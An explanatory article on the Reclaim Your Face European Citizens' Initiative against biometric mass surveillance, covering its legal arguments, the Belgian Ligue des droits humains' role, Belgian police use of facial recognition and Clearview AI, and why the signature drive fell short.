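# The Ligue des droits humains in the Reclaim Your Face coalition and citizens' initiative

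## What the initiative asked for and how a European Citizens' Initiative works

Reclaim Your Face is a European coalition of civil society groups that wants the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance. It is led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network based in Brussels, and its campaign partners include the Ligue des droits humains (LDH), the human rights league of French-speaking Belgium. From 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022, the coalition ran a European Citizens' Initiative, the procedure by which one million EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. The initiative gathered almost 80,000 signatures, too few to require a reply from the Commission.

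### Biometric mass surveillance

A camera above the entrance hall of a railway station can be connected to facial recognition software, which finds each face in the picture and converts it into a template, a numerical representation of the face. The software then compares the template with those on a watchlist, such as one of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when it finds a match. Even if the police want only one person, the system has to scan everyone who walks in, and a commuter who is on no list can refuse only by staying out of the station. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) contrasts this with unlocking a phone, where the device compares its owner's face with a single template that the owner chose to store there.

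The station camera performs remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. Operators can do this live or afterwards, from recordings. The campaign uses its own, wider term, biometric mass surveillance, for any indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted capture and analysis of people's faces, bodies or behaviour in public or publicly accessible spaces. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) defines the practice as large-scale collection that is indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted and that passers-by neither control nor know about. A system still meets this definition if it deletes the data of people who match no one in the database.

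One of EDRi's examples is close to the station case. In 2019 Belgian police used live facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport to check all visitors against a watchlist, which EDRi says was unlawful. Another example is a system in the Italian town of Como that was meant to detect loitering, which involves judging people's behaviour without needing to know who they are. "Arbitrarily targeted" is the loosest part of the definition. It seems to cover cases such as EDRi's Slovenian example, in which police singled out anyone who attended a protest, without suspecting any particular person.

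### From position paper to registered initiative

In May 2020, before the coalition formed, EDRi published *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), which counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with such technologies in public spaces and called for an immediate and indefinite ban. Reclaim Your Face says that 12 organisations came together in October 2020 to campaign for one. They went public on 12 November with EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020). The coalition grew from 22 groups on 11 January 2021 (EDRi, 2021) to 39 on 17 February, the day signature collection opened (EDRi, *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together*, 2021). An ordinary online petition had meanwhile drawn almost 14,000 names, but these did not count towards the initiative.

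On 15 October 2020, four weeks before the public launch, the organisers asked the Commission to register their initiative. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the first version also asked the Commission to adopt a recommendation, launch infringement procedures and carry out research. A citizens' initiative can ask only for a proposal for a legal act, so on 11 November the Commission told the organisers that it could not register the whole text. They sent an amended version on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021.

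The Commission registered the initiative because it found it legally admissible. It checked that the organisers' group met the formal conditions, that the initiative was not manifestly abusive, frivolous or contrary to EU values, and that no part of it manifestly fell outside the Commission's powers to propose legislation. The Commission had not analysed the substance at this stage (Wahl, 2021, *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*).

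EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) treated the initiative's registration as recognition that the EU had the power to act, which some politicians and analysts had doubted. The decision partly supports this reading, since the Commission named two treaty articles on which a proposal could rest, Article 16(2) on data protection and Article 114 on the internal market, and mentioned a ban as one possibility. But the Commission only had to find that the request did not manifestly exceed its powers, which is a low bar, and registration did not commit it to any action.

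### The demand and the legal argument

The initiative asked for a new EU legal act that "explicitly and specifically prohibits biometric mass surveillance", according to the registered text reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. The ban would apply to both public and private bodies, including police forces and supermarkets. It would cover development and deployment "even on a trial basis", as well as ordinary use. The mention of trials mattered in practice because Como had installed and tested its system for months.

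The initiative's main objectives and its annex differ on how absolute a ban the organisers wanted. The main objectives concern uses that "can lead to unlawful mass surveillance", and rule out the systems "insofar as" they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with fundamental rights. Read strictly, this wording would allow a use shown to be necessary and proportionate. The annex leaves little room for such exceptions. In it, the organisers ask for a prohibition on biometric identification, profiling and related processing in public or publicly accessible spaces, including online spaces, because they regard these practices as inherently unnecessary and disproportionate. The Commission seems to have noticed the ambiguity, since it wrote that the choice of treaty article would depend on whether the law banned the use of biometrics or strictly regulated it.

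The annex also lists four accompanying measures the organisers wanted: guidance for member states, an end to Commission funding for research into these technologies, a duty on states to notify their data protection authorities before using them, and a legal role for the EU's ethics guidelines on AI. All four fell outside the registration because none was a request for a legal act. The European Commission added that a future proposal could take up the guidance, the role of the authorities and the ethics guidelines, but it did not include the end to funding.

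The organisers asked for a new law although EU law already restricted the use of biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, forbids processing biometric data to identify people, with exceptions that include one for substantial public interest. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), its counterpart for the police, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary. The organisers accepted these principles but argued that the exceptions were too broad. They wrote in the annex that the LED in particular gave member states the discretion to pass national laws permitting uses that amount to mass surveillance. Authorities had deployed systems without evidence of a prior impact assessment, and courts and data protection authorities then had to strike them down one at a time.

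The events in Como only partly support the argument. The Italian data protection authority told the town to turn its system off, so existing law had some effect, but it did so after months of testing and after campaigners and journalists had obtained the documents. The organisers also somewhat overstated the LED's protections when they asked for a law that would build on its "general prohibitions". EDRi itself later wrote that the directive contains no clear prohibition on processing biometric data. If that is right, the organisers' case for a new law was strongest for police use.

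A year earlier, the European Commission had taken a different approach. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published that February to consult the public on future AI rules, proposed sorting applications by risk. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use carried significant risks, but remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk. Makers and users of these systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight, and the systems would be assessed before use, which could involve testing, inspection or certification. These rules would add to data protection law, which, in the Commission's reading, already required such identification to be duly justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards.

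The Commission did not rule out a ban and promised a European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. By late November 2020, however, Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, had said she saw no need for additional rules on biometrics, according to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020).

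The two sides disagreed about whether proportionality can vary from case to case. The Commission held that the effect on fundamental rights differs considerably with the purpose, context and scope of the use. If so, it makes sense to assess each system and attach safeguards. The organisers replied in their annex that a full examination of those effects could only have led the Commission to find such uses disproportionate. They objected to the scanning itself, which assessing each system would not resolve, because even an error-free system trained on impeccable data would still scan every passenger in the station. They did not show in the annex that no purpose, such as finding a kidnapped child, could ever justify the scanning. Readers who think some purpose could justify it will find the Commission's approach more natural.

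### The procedure, from registration to reply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2019) sets the rules. An initiative starts with a group of at least seven EU citizens who live in seven different member states. They must be natural persons, although they may set up a legal entity solely to manage the initiative. An existing association such as LDH can therefore promote an initiative but cannot formally be its organiser. Two members act as contacts for the EU institutions; for Reclaim Your Face, they were Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, and Riccardo Coluccini. The group sends its text to the Commission, which normally decides within two months whether to register the initiative.

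The organisers then choose a starting date, no more than six months after registration, and have twelve months from that date to collect signatures. The Commission later extended the period for this initiative because of the Covid-19 pandemic. A signature is legally a "statement of support", an official form that a citizen completes online or on paper, with identity data for later checks. According to Reclaim Your Face, some countries required a postal address and date of birth, while others, including Belgium, required a personal identification number. Only EU citizens may sign, once each, and they must be old enough to vote in European elections, or 16 where a member state allows it. Each signature counts towards the total for the signatory's country of nationality, so a French citizen who signs in Brussels adds to the French total.

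To be valid, an initiative needs one million signatures in all and must also reach a national threshold in at least a quarter of the member states, which with 27 members means seven. The threshold is the number of members of the European Parliament that a country elects, multiplied by the total number of members:

national threshold = the country's seats × all seats in the Parliament

When the Commission registered this initiative, the Parliament had 705 seats. Belgium elected 21 members, so its threshold was 21 × 705 = 14,805, the figure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1673* (2019). Germany's was 67,680 and Malta's 4,230. The Belgian figure has since risen to 15,840, but the law fixes the thresholds at the time of registration.

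The national thresholds are much easier to meet than the requirement of one million signatures in total. The seven lowest add up to 36,660 signatures and the seven highest to just under 299,000, so a campaign can meet them and still be hundreds of thousands of signatures short. The thresholds prevent a campaign from collecting its million signatures in only one or two large countries.

If an initiative meets both conditions, the organisers have three months to send the signatures to the national authorities. Each authority then has three months to verify its own nationals' signatures, which it may do by random sample, and certify how many are valid. The organisers have three months from the last certificate to submit the initiative to the Commission. The Commission publishes it and forwards it to the other EU institutions and the national parliaments.

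The institutions' substantive obligations to the organisers begin only at this stage. The Commission must meet them within one month of the submission. The European Parliament must hold a public hearing within three months, with the Commission represented, and then assess the political support for the initiative. Within six months of publication, the Commission must set out in a formal communication its legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, "if any", and its reasons. It need not propose a law. If everyone used the full time allowed, the communication would arrive about fifteen months after collection closed.

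The campaign's own summaries of these rules are mostly accurate. The Reclaim Your Face website correctly told supporters that the Commission would have to meet the organisers and issue a communication if the initiative succeeded. But it understated the Parliament's role by saying the Commission "may ask for a debate" there, when a hearing is compulsory whether or not the Commission asks for one. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?* overstated the effect of a successful initiative by calling it "legally binding on the European Commission", although the guide later explained that the Commission might decide not to act. It also said that EDRi ran the initiative "on behalf of the European Commission", but under the Regulation a group of citizens runs an initiative and addresses it to the Commission.

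If an initiative falls short, the Commission closes it and publishes a notice in its register, and no meeting, hearing or communication follows. The organisers are not allowed to send their signatures for verification, because the European Parliament and Council reserved that step for initiatives that have reached the minimum numbers. No national authority has therefore certified the total of almost 80,000 signatures collected. EDRi had told supporters that each signature would help in any case, as evidence to show to members of the Parliament and to the governments then negotiating the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Such evidence might persuade them, but the procedure did not oblige them to respond to it.

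## The Ligue des droits humains and the other Belgian partners

LDH has defended human rights in French-speaking Belgium since 1901. It is a non-profit association with local branches in five Walloon towns, and it belongs to the International Federation for Human Rights, which brings together similar leagues worldwide. According to *Belgian League of Human Rights*, a profile by the European civil liberties organisation Liberties, LDH educates the public, trains adults and presses politicians on subjects from prisons and migration to privacy.

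The Ligue des droits humains (LDH) also goes to court. *État des droits humains en Belgique* (2022), its annual report on 2021, describes its challenge to a law on keeping communications metadata, such as the time, length and location of phone calls. The Belgian Constitutional Court partly annulled the law in April 2021. In LDH's summary, the court held that general and indiscriminate surveillance of people was incompatible with democratic values. Reclaim Your Face made the same objection to cameras that scan everyone who passes.

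Two other leagues are easy to confuse with LDH. The French Ligue des droits de l'Homme has the same initials and also joined the coalition, so the campaign website added "BE" and "FR" to the two leagues' names. The Liga voor Mensenrechten is LDH's Dutch-speaking counterpart in Belgium. It is a separate organisation, but the two often work together. In 2021 they sued the Belgian state together over the legal basis of its Covid-19 measures. They won in March but lost on appeal in June. The same year, LDH's Police Watch, which monitors police violence, became a national project run with the Liga.

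### LDH's place in the coalition

By 28 February 2021, eleven days after signature collection began, the Reclaim Your Face website listed LDH as one of about 20 campaign partners, along with the French league, Amnesty International and the German Informatics Society. The site listed the coalition's other 18 organisations, including EDRi and the French group La Quadrature du Net, as leaders of the movement. The coalition invited more organisations to get involved but did not explain beside the list what a partner had to do. The listing therefore shows that LDH publicly backed the campaign early on, but not how much work it put in.

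Two more campaign partners, Datapanik and Ministry of Privacy, appear to be Belgian, although the coalition gave no country for either. None of the leading organisations was specifically Belgian.

The Liga was in neither group. Its connection to the campaign was through EDRi. *Protect My Face* (EDRi, 2023) describes the Liga as an EDRi member and LDH as a Reclaim Your Face partner, and says EDRi had worked with both for many years to call for a ban. That makes the Liga an ally on the issue, but its EDRi membership does not by itself show that it helped to collect signatures.

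### Facial recognition at Brussels Airport

The Belgian federal police had tried facial recognition before the coalition existed. Early in 2017, the operator of Brussels Airport, in Zaventem, bought software so that the airport police could test a system with four cameras. The tests produced many false matches and ended that March. *Proposition de résolution pour la mise en place d'un moratoire* (Vanden Burre, Soors and De Smet, 2020) gives this account, based on a 2019 report by the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière (COC), which supervises how Belgian police handle data.

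In July 2019 the head of the federal police, Marc De Mesmaeker, announced that facial recognition was coming to Brussels Airport. According to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to be equipped with facial recognition cameras*, he had just seen customs officers use it in São Paulo and was impressed that it picked out people with a record. He argued, reasonably, that the police would no longer need a hundred officers to pull passengers out of queues at random. But the cameras scan every passenger, whereas random checks, which also affect innocent people, stop only some.

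The police also maintained that they already had a legal basis and that the law did not need to change. The Brussels Times reported in its coverage of the COC's inquiry that the law let the police use smart cameras but not put the footage into a database, and that they said they aimed to work without a database.

The COC disagreed. It found that the law on policing defined smart cameras but did not state when or under what conditions the police could use them for facial recognition, how they should store the images, or which data they had to keep. On 16 September 2019 the COC told the airport police to suspend the system and its processing of biometric data, so some processing had presumably continued or resumed after the 2017 tests.

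In March 2020 the minister Philippe De Backer told a parliamentary committee that Belgian law allowed smart surveillance cameras to consult files of personal data only for recognising number plates. The law therefore barred both private individuals and public authorities from using cameras with facial recognition. He said he did not oppose innovation in itself but wanted great caution, and he favoured the moratorium that the European Commission had considered and then dropped from its plans for AI.

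### The police and Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells police forces software to search them. An officer uploads a picture and receives any similar faces in the company's database, with links to the pages where they appeared. By the time of the Belgian inquiry, the company was advertising a database of more than ten billion images.

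In February 2020 the press reported that Belgian police might be using Clearview, and the COC asked them whether this was true. The police replied in May that the federal police, as an organisation, knew of no use of facial recognition software. In August 2021 the American news site BuzzFeed News reported that the Belgian federal police had made between 100 and 500 searches. The COC asked again, and in September De Mesmaeker acknowledged that officers had tried Clearview.

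The interior minister, answering questions in parliament on 6 October 2021, admitted that two investigators had had access to a temporary test licence for Clearview during a meeting at Europol, the EU's police agency, in October 2019. The minister said that the police did not use Clearview structurally, and that they would not use it because Belgian law did not allow it.

The Organe de contrôle de l'information policière gave a fuller account in its inspection report of 4 February 2022. The Europol meeting was a task force on identifying victims of child sexual abuse, and the officers used Clearview on images from an American centre for missing and exploited children. They also tried it on photographs of themselves, colleagues and acquaintances. They continued to use it after the meeting, contrary to the impression the minister had given. Three officers had opened accounts, and the last search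 was on 10 February 2020. Clearview counted 78 searches in all.

According to the police, none of the searches helped an investigation. The COC could not verify this because the officers had left no trace of them in police databases. The officers had regarded Clearview as a kind of internet search engine for pictures already public. The COC objected that they had sent photographs from police files, including pictures of victims, to a private company outside the EU and had lost control over how the company used them.

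The COC concluded that the searches and the transfer of photographs had no legal basis, which the police did not dispute. It ordered the police to demand that Clearview delete the photographs and the biometric data derived from them, and warned that any future use of Clearview or a similar service would be illegal. It criticised the denial of May 2020 most sharply. The unit's management had had written notice of the searches since 7 November 2019, had tolerated them and had even considered buying a subscription. De Mesmaeker attributed the false answer to a combination of circumstances and saw no deliberate concealment. The police also pointed out that the trial was short and the service had a heavy workload, but the COC considered this irrelevant to the transfer of data.

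EDRi later wrote that the police had used Clearview "despite a warning" from their oversight body. This is correct only if EDRi meant the COC's decision on the airport in September 2019, a month before the first search. The warning about Clearview itself came two years after the last search.

Of the two Belgian cases, the one at the airport fits the campaign's definition of biometric mass surveillance better. There, the police wanted to compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people. With Clearview, they started from one suspect or victim and searched for that person in a database, which the COC classed as targeted recognition. The argument for calling Clearview mass surveillance is that the company had filled its database with the faces of people whom no police force was looking for. The initiative's annex covered publicly accessible online spaces, so its definition would probably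 have included this collection of faces too.

Both cases are also relevant to the coalition's claim that existing law was too weak. Belgian law already did not allow what the police had done, and the COC said so each time. But the COC depended on the police to answer truthfully, and it learned about Clearview from journalists after the searches had ended. A new EU prohibition would not have made such searches easier to discover.

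### The proposed moratorium

On 16 June 2020, between the airport decision and the Clearview admission, Vanden Burre and two other members of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives proposed a resolution for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition software in fixed and mobile security cameras, in public and private places. The proposal was more modest than the coalition's demand because it was temporary and limited to cameras. Read literally, it would not have covered officers who uploaded photographs from case files to Clearview.

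The three members cited studies of the technology's errors, including one which found that systems from IBM and Microsoft identified the gender of white men much more reliably than that of women or people with darker skin. They also quoted at length an objection to bans from Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist. He had argued that banning facial recognition would achieve little if operators could switch to identifying people by their phones. He thought the law should regulate how anyone may identify people, combine data about them and treat them differently as a result. This is a serious problem for a campaign about biometrics, because tracking by phone can also end anonymity in public. A biometric ban would therefore be incomplete, but not useless, because people can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home and have no equivalent way to avoid facial recognition.

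The Chamber's interior committee was still discussing the moratorium on 9 March 2022, when it questioned the COC about Clearview. Chanson (2022), in *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*, recorded support for the moratorium from the Greens and the French-speaking Socialists. Tim Vandenput, of the Flemish liberal party Open Vld, preferred supervised trials because he feared that the police would keep using the technology without a legal framework during a moratorium. He suggested using cameras at points of entry to Belgium to check arrivals against the national database of terrorism suspects. A member of the Flemish nationalist N-VA also asked about a legal framework for trials.

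The COC's representative, Frank Schuermans, was also open to trials and said that legislation to permit them was the only workable approach. However, he warned of large margins of error and said that the only independent study of police use he knew of, by the University of Essex, had been extremely negative. The COC's Clearview report had listed safeguards for any future law on facial recognition, such as prior approval by a magistrate or by the COC itself, and said that such a law might follow a moratorium. The final outcome of the resolution is unclear.

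The debate in the Chamber made the European initiative particularly important in Belgium. The police lacked a legal basis for facial recognition, but parliament could give them one, and several parties wanted at least to explore that option. An EU-wide ban would have removed it. Vandenput's border cameras, for example, would have scanned every arrival to find a few suspects, the practice the organisers wanted to prohibit even as a trial.

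### What LDH published on the subject

LDH took up algorithmic surveillance in its annual report, published in January 2022 while the initiative was still collecting signatures. Its director, Pierre-Arnaud Perrouty, wrote in the introduction that the spread of surveillance tools and their algorithms raised many questions that still received too little attention. For an article on the subject, LDH's communications officer, Aline Wavreille, interviewed Corentin Debailleul, a doctoral researcher in geography, and Jérémy Grosman, a doctoral researcher in philosophy.

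The article's discussion of cameras began with the Brussels police, who were using software to analyse live images. According to Debailleul, the software looked for gatherings, people loitering beside cars, dumped rubbish and smoke. He pointed out that someone had to decide beforehand what counted as a nuisance. A gathering is not wrong in itself, but software can easily detect one because it forms a patch of pixels. This led Wavreille to ask how far technical convenience determines what the police pay attention to.

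This concern is close to the campaign's own, and the loitering alerts resemble the system in Como. Detecting smoke or rubbish, however, does not have to involve biometric surveillance.

Wavreille then reported that the European Parliament had called in October 2021 for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, though she did not explicitly endorse the call. She also reported that the federal police had tested Clearview although Belgian law did not allow it. The rest of the article covered algorithms in public administration, including checks for social security fraud, and ended with a demand for democratic control. Debailleul, who said "we're not techno-reactionaries", wanted to slow down and ask what each system was for, who had a say in it and how people could appeal. These questions suit systems that may be acceptable, whereas the coalition held that biometric mass surveillance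 never was. One can want both a ban on some uses and public debate about the others, but LDH did not argue for a ban in this article.

Neither the article nor the report's month-by-month review of 2021 mentions Reclaim Your Face or its initiative. In the review's June entries, however, LDH described a petition it had launched with other groups for more openness about Walloon arms exports, and noted that it had gathered enough signatures for a hearing in the Walloon Parliament. The omission therefore suggests that the initiative was not among the campaigns LDH most wanted to highlight that year. LDH may still have promoted it through newsletters, social media or events that an annual review would not record.

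## Collecting signatures in Europe and in Belgium, February 2021 to August 2022

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021. Eleven days later the counter on Reclaim Your Face's website stood at 31,284, or about 2,800 signatures a day. This initial pace was slightly above the roughly 2,740 a day needed to reach one million in the twelve months the organisers expected to have.

Signatures never came in at anything near that pace again. Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), a letter from 52 organisations to Didier Reynders, the European commissioner for justice, gives a total of just over 43,500 by 1 April. In mid-December Reclaim Your Face thanked almost 65,000 signatories, and on 2 May 2022 the counter on its website showed 70,864. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final total as 78,092, a little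 under 8% of what the initiative needed.

| Date | Signatures | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2021 | 31,284 | about 2,800 (since opening) |
| 1 April 2021 | over 43,500 | about 380 |
| Mid-December 2021 | almost 65,000 | about 80 |
| 2 May 2022 | 70,864 | about 40 |
| 1 August 2022 | 78,092 | about 80 |

Because of the pandemic, the Commission moved the deadline from 16 February to 1 August 2022. This gave the organisers 531 days in all and lowered the average they needed to about 1,880 signatures a day. The extra five and a half months brought in few signatures, at most the 13,000 or so collected between mid-December and the close.

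The coalition collected two-fifths of all its signatures in the first eleven days, and more than half by 1 April. The partner organisations had presumably written to their own supporters first, and some of the almost 14,000 people who had signed the earlier online petition probably signed again. After that, the coalition had to persuade people who did not already follow its members.

### How the coalition looked for signatures

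The coalition refused to pay for targeted advertising, in which a social media company uses its data on users to choose who sees an advertisement. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), published on the last day of collection, called such advertisements "surveillance ads". Buying them would have been inconsistent with the campaign's opposition to profiling people by their faces, since they rely on profiling people by their clicks. According to the article, partners and their supporters reached every signatory directly, through shared posts, newsletters and conversations in the street.

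During 2021 the pandemic limited what activists could do in person. Some wore paper bags over their heads in public places to start conversations about facial recognition. Others posted coordinated Twitter messages urging Margrethe Vestager and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, not to bargain away people's rights in trade talks. These actions could attract attention, but passers-by who wanted to sign the initiative still had to fill in an official form at home.

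Most people signed online. By the time the Commission extended the deadline, the form was available in 13 languages, including Belgium's three official languages, Dutch, French and German. A contractor ran the system and stored the signatures in an encrypted database. EDRi explained that the organisers could not check whether a particular person's data was in it. They could send updates only to signatories who had chosen to leave contact details. These limits protected people's data, but they must also have made it harder to ask signatories to recruit their friends.

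Supporters could also sign on paper by downloading the form for their nationality and returning it by email, or by post to EDRi's office in Brussels, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Sign the ECI on paper*. Once the pandemic allowed, the coalition held a training course for volunteers who wanted to collect signatures in person. More than 80 people from over seven countries learned about biometric mass surveillance, the data protection rules for initiatives and ways of approaching strangers.

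Activists then collected signatures on paper in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Czechia and Greece. In May 2022 they were in the streets of Milan, Turin, Rome and Athens. The Czech group IuRe talked to people in Prague that month, and between April and July it took the campaign to five festivals and to screenings of its own film about critics of digital technology. The daily average rose from about 40 signatures to about 80 after the beginning of May. The street collection may explain the rise, but so could appeals to sign before the deadline.

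The coalition had little money for this work. On its website, Reclaim Your Face declared six contributions between October 2020 and August 2021, totalling €46,786. EDRi gave €44,786 and the German group Digitalcourage gave €2,000. LDH is not listed as a funder, though it could have contributed staff time or publicity that the list does not show.

### Belgium

The initiative needed 14,805 signatures to reach the national threshold for Belgium. The Dutch-language paper form that Reclaim Your Face (2021) prepared for Belgians had fields for full first names, surnames, personal identification number, date and signature. Only Belgians could sign it, so a volunteer in Brussels, where many residents come from other EU countries, would have needed a separate form for each nationality.

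The campaign's closing article gives no total for Belgium. Its only national figure is for Germany, where almost 30,000 people signed, less than half of the threshold of 67,680, even though more than 16 organisations worked on the campaign there and held over 14 events. During collection, EDRi pointed readers to a chart showing how close each country was to its threshold, but the counter on the campaign's page about the initiative now shows zero.

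The German figure leaves a little over 48,000 signatures for the other 26 countries together. Belgium would have had to supply almost a third of these to reach its threshold of 14,805. Its usual share is far smaller. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2024), an EU platform that advises organisers, published signature totals by country for initiatives that ran from January 2020 and had not succeeded by May 2024. Belgians had supplied 80,004 of those signatures, about 3.5% of the total from outside Germany. Belgium is therefore very unlikely to have reached its threshold for this initiative.

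In its closing article, the coalition did not list Belgium among the countries where campaigners collected signatures on the street, and it did not mention LDH. It also described national campaigns in six countries, with results such as the withdrawal of a surveillance bill in Serbia and a fine for Clearview AI in Italy, but none in Belgium. The coalition presented these as examples from a longer list, so people may still have collected signatures in Belgium, but the omission suggests that the coalition had no large Belgian effort to report.

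LDH also did not sign the April 2021 letter. None of the 52 organisations that signed gave Belgium as its country, although Reynders is Belgian and a Belgian human rights league would have been an obvious signatory. The French Ligue des droits de l'Homme did sign, so LDH is easily mistaken for a signatory.

The coalition followed events in Belgium. A May 2022 open letter to members of the European Parliament, in Statewatch's *EU MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance*, noted that the Belgian parliament was considering a moratorium. The debate in the Chamber and the police's admission about Clearview had given campaigners in Belgium good reasons to approach the public.

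Belgium seems to have lacked an organisation responsible for turning this interest into signatures. Each of the five countries with reported street collection had a national digital rights group among the coalition's leading organisations, such as Homo Digitalis in Greece and D3 in Portugal, but Belgium did not. However, the coalition reported no street collection in France or the Netherlands either, although each had a leading organisation.

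### Why the initiative fell short

The organisers emphasised their refusal to use targeted advertising, which EDRi called an "extra disadvantage" compared with most other initiatives. Reclaim Your Face wrote in the closing article that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached one million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media.

Reclaim Your Face gave no source for the claim about advertising. The budgets that organisers report are not enough to confirm or refute it, because they give totals without showing what the money bought, but they make it doubtful that advertising was always decisive. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2023) lists €23,651 for Stop Vivisection, an initiative against animal experiments and one of the six. That is about half of Reclaim Your Face's budget and little more than two cents for each of the million signatures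 required. Stop Vivisection therefore cannot have bought much targeted advertising, if it bought any.

By the same calculation, advertising could have helped Reclaim Your Face only to a limited extent. The initiative ended about 922,000 signatures short. If the organisers had spent their whole declared budget on advertisements, they would have had five cents for each missing signature and nothing left for the collection system or the training course. They would have needed to drop the principle and either raise much more money or hope that people would share the advertisements for free.

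More money would not have guaranteed success. Good Clothes, Fair Pay, an initiative on wages in the clothing industry, reported €730,516 in funding and failed. Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics succeeded with about €2.16 million, but Stop Finning, a campaign against the trade in shark fins, succeeded with €17,360. At least four of the 14 initiatives that had succeeded by February 2026 reported less funding than Reclaim Your Face, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026).

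One of those four reported no funding. It sought to ban conversion practices, which are attempts to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. A 21-year-old student in Lyon and two friends founded an association to campaign for the ban, and they emailed organisations that might join them more than 500 times, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum. Reported budgets probably miss much of what partners and volunteers contribute, so the campaign may still have had costs. But it does show that organisers can succeed without a large central fund if enough other people do the work.

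The pandemic is a weaker explanation than it seems. It hampered street collection, and the rise in the daily average in the last three months is some evidence that this mattered. But the coalition collected signatures fastest in February and March 2021, when it was collecting online and restrictions were widespread. Stop Finning and Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics also collected during the pandemic years and still passed one million. The volunteers could not have made up the difference on paper either, since 80 people would each have needed to collect about 11,500 signatures to supply the missing 922,000.

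Asking for identity data probably lost the initiative some support. Belgium is one of 18 member states whose citizens must give an identification number, and people worried about surveillance may be especially reluctant to type it into a website, even if the organisers protect it well. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum compared signatures with population for initiatives that used the Commission's collection system between January 2020 and May 2023. All nine countries that ask for an address and date of birth had more signatures per inhabitant than 16 of the 18 that ask for a number.

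That comparison mixes the effect of the form with many other differences between countries, since the 18 include most of central and eastern Europe. Belgium is more like its neighbours France, Germany and the Netherlands, which all ask for an address and date of birth. Belgian signatures amounted to 0.38% of the population, against 0.48% in France and 0.55% in both Germany and the Netherlands. If the identification number explained this entire gap, it would have reduced the number of Belgian signatures by between a fifth and a third. Such a loss could matter to an initiative close to a threshold, but this one was far from one.

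A later initiative under the same rules suggests that the identification number did not prevent a good result in Belgium. The Forum's data show 287,008 Belgian signatures for successful initiatives in May 2023 and 314,761 a year later, after Fur Free Europe, an initiative to ban fur farming, had joined the list. The difference implies that about 27,750 Belgians signed that initiative, nearly twice the threshold that Reclaim Your Face faced. But Fur Free Europe had reported €1.9 million in funding, so its result is better evidence about the effect of the identification number than about what LDH and its partners could have achieved with their means.

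EDRi was probably right that most EU citizens do not know they can sign a citizens' initiative, which helps to explain why so few initiatives have succeeded. But the successful ones faced the same lack of awareness, so it cannot explain why Reclaim Your Face did so much worse than they did. The rule that only EU citizens can sign may have hurt this coalition a little more than most, because it worked with groups that defend migrants, some of whom could not sign.

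The size of the audience the coalition could reach is a more convincing explanation. By the end it had 76 member organisations, which it estimated represented over half a million supporters. Even if half a million of them had signed, the initiative would have been only halfway to its target. The final total equalled roughly a sixth of that number, and some signatories must have come from outside the group. Without advertising, the coalition needed each supporter to bring in others, but signatures fell from 2,800 a day to 380 within weeks, which indicates that this did not happen on a large scale.

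Other campaigns could draw on larger movements. Six of the first ten successful initiatives concerned animals, a cause with many long-established membership organisations. Public service unions led Right2Water, the first initiative to reach one million signatures. Reclaim Your Face also had a union federation, UNI Europa, as a partner. But an organisation could be listed as a partner without asking its members to sign, and the coalition did not publish how many signatures each organisation brought in.

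Public opinion was probably not the main obstacle. In the annex to the initiative, the organisers cited a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their facial data with public authorities and 94% opposed sharing it with private companies. People who oppose sharing their data may still accept police using cameras to look for a wanted person, but the survey suggests that many more people might have agreed with the campaign than it reached.

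## What became of the demand in EU and Belgian law, 2021 to 2026

The Commission never had to answer the organisers, but when signature collection closed, the EU was already negotiating a law that would settle much of what they had asked for. In its closing article, Reclaim Your Face claimed to have influenced those negotiations. It quoted an "insider" at the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, who called the initiative the "most politically powerful ECI ever".

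The campaign did not name this person or give reasons for the judgement. The same remark, preceded by "perhaps", appears in the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Other Stories*, a collection about initiatives that fell short but still had an impact. The Forum counts Reclaim Your Face among these initiatives and credits it with an "outsized influence" and with contributing directly to the ban in the European Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act.

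The Forum is an EU platform, but its account is not independent confirmation. It introduces the collection as stories of initiatives whose organisers "found that they had an impact", and its account relies largely on the campaign's own web pages. It also credits the initiative with prompting the Hamburg data protection authority's decision against Clearview AI, but the authority acted in January 2021, before the initiative opened for signature.

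### Did the initiative bring the ban closer?

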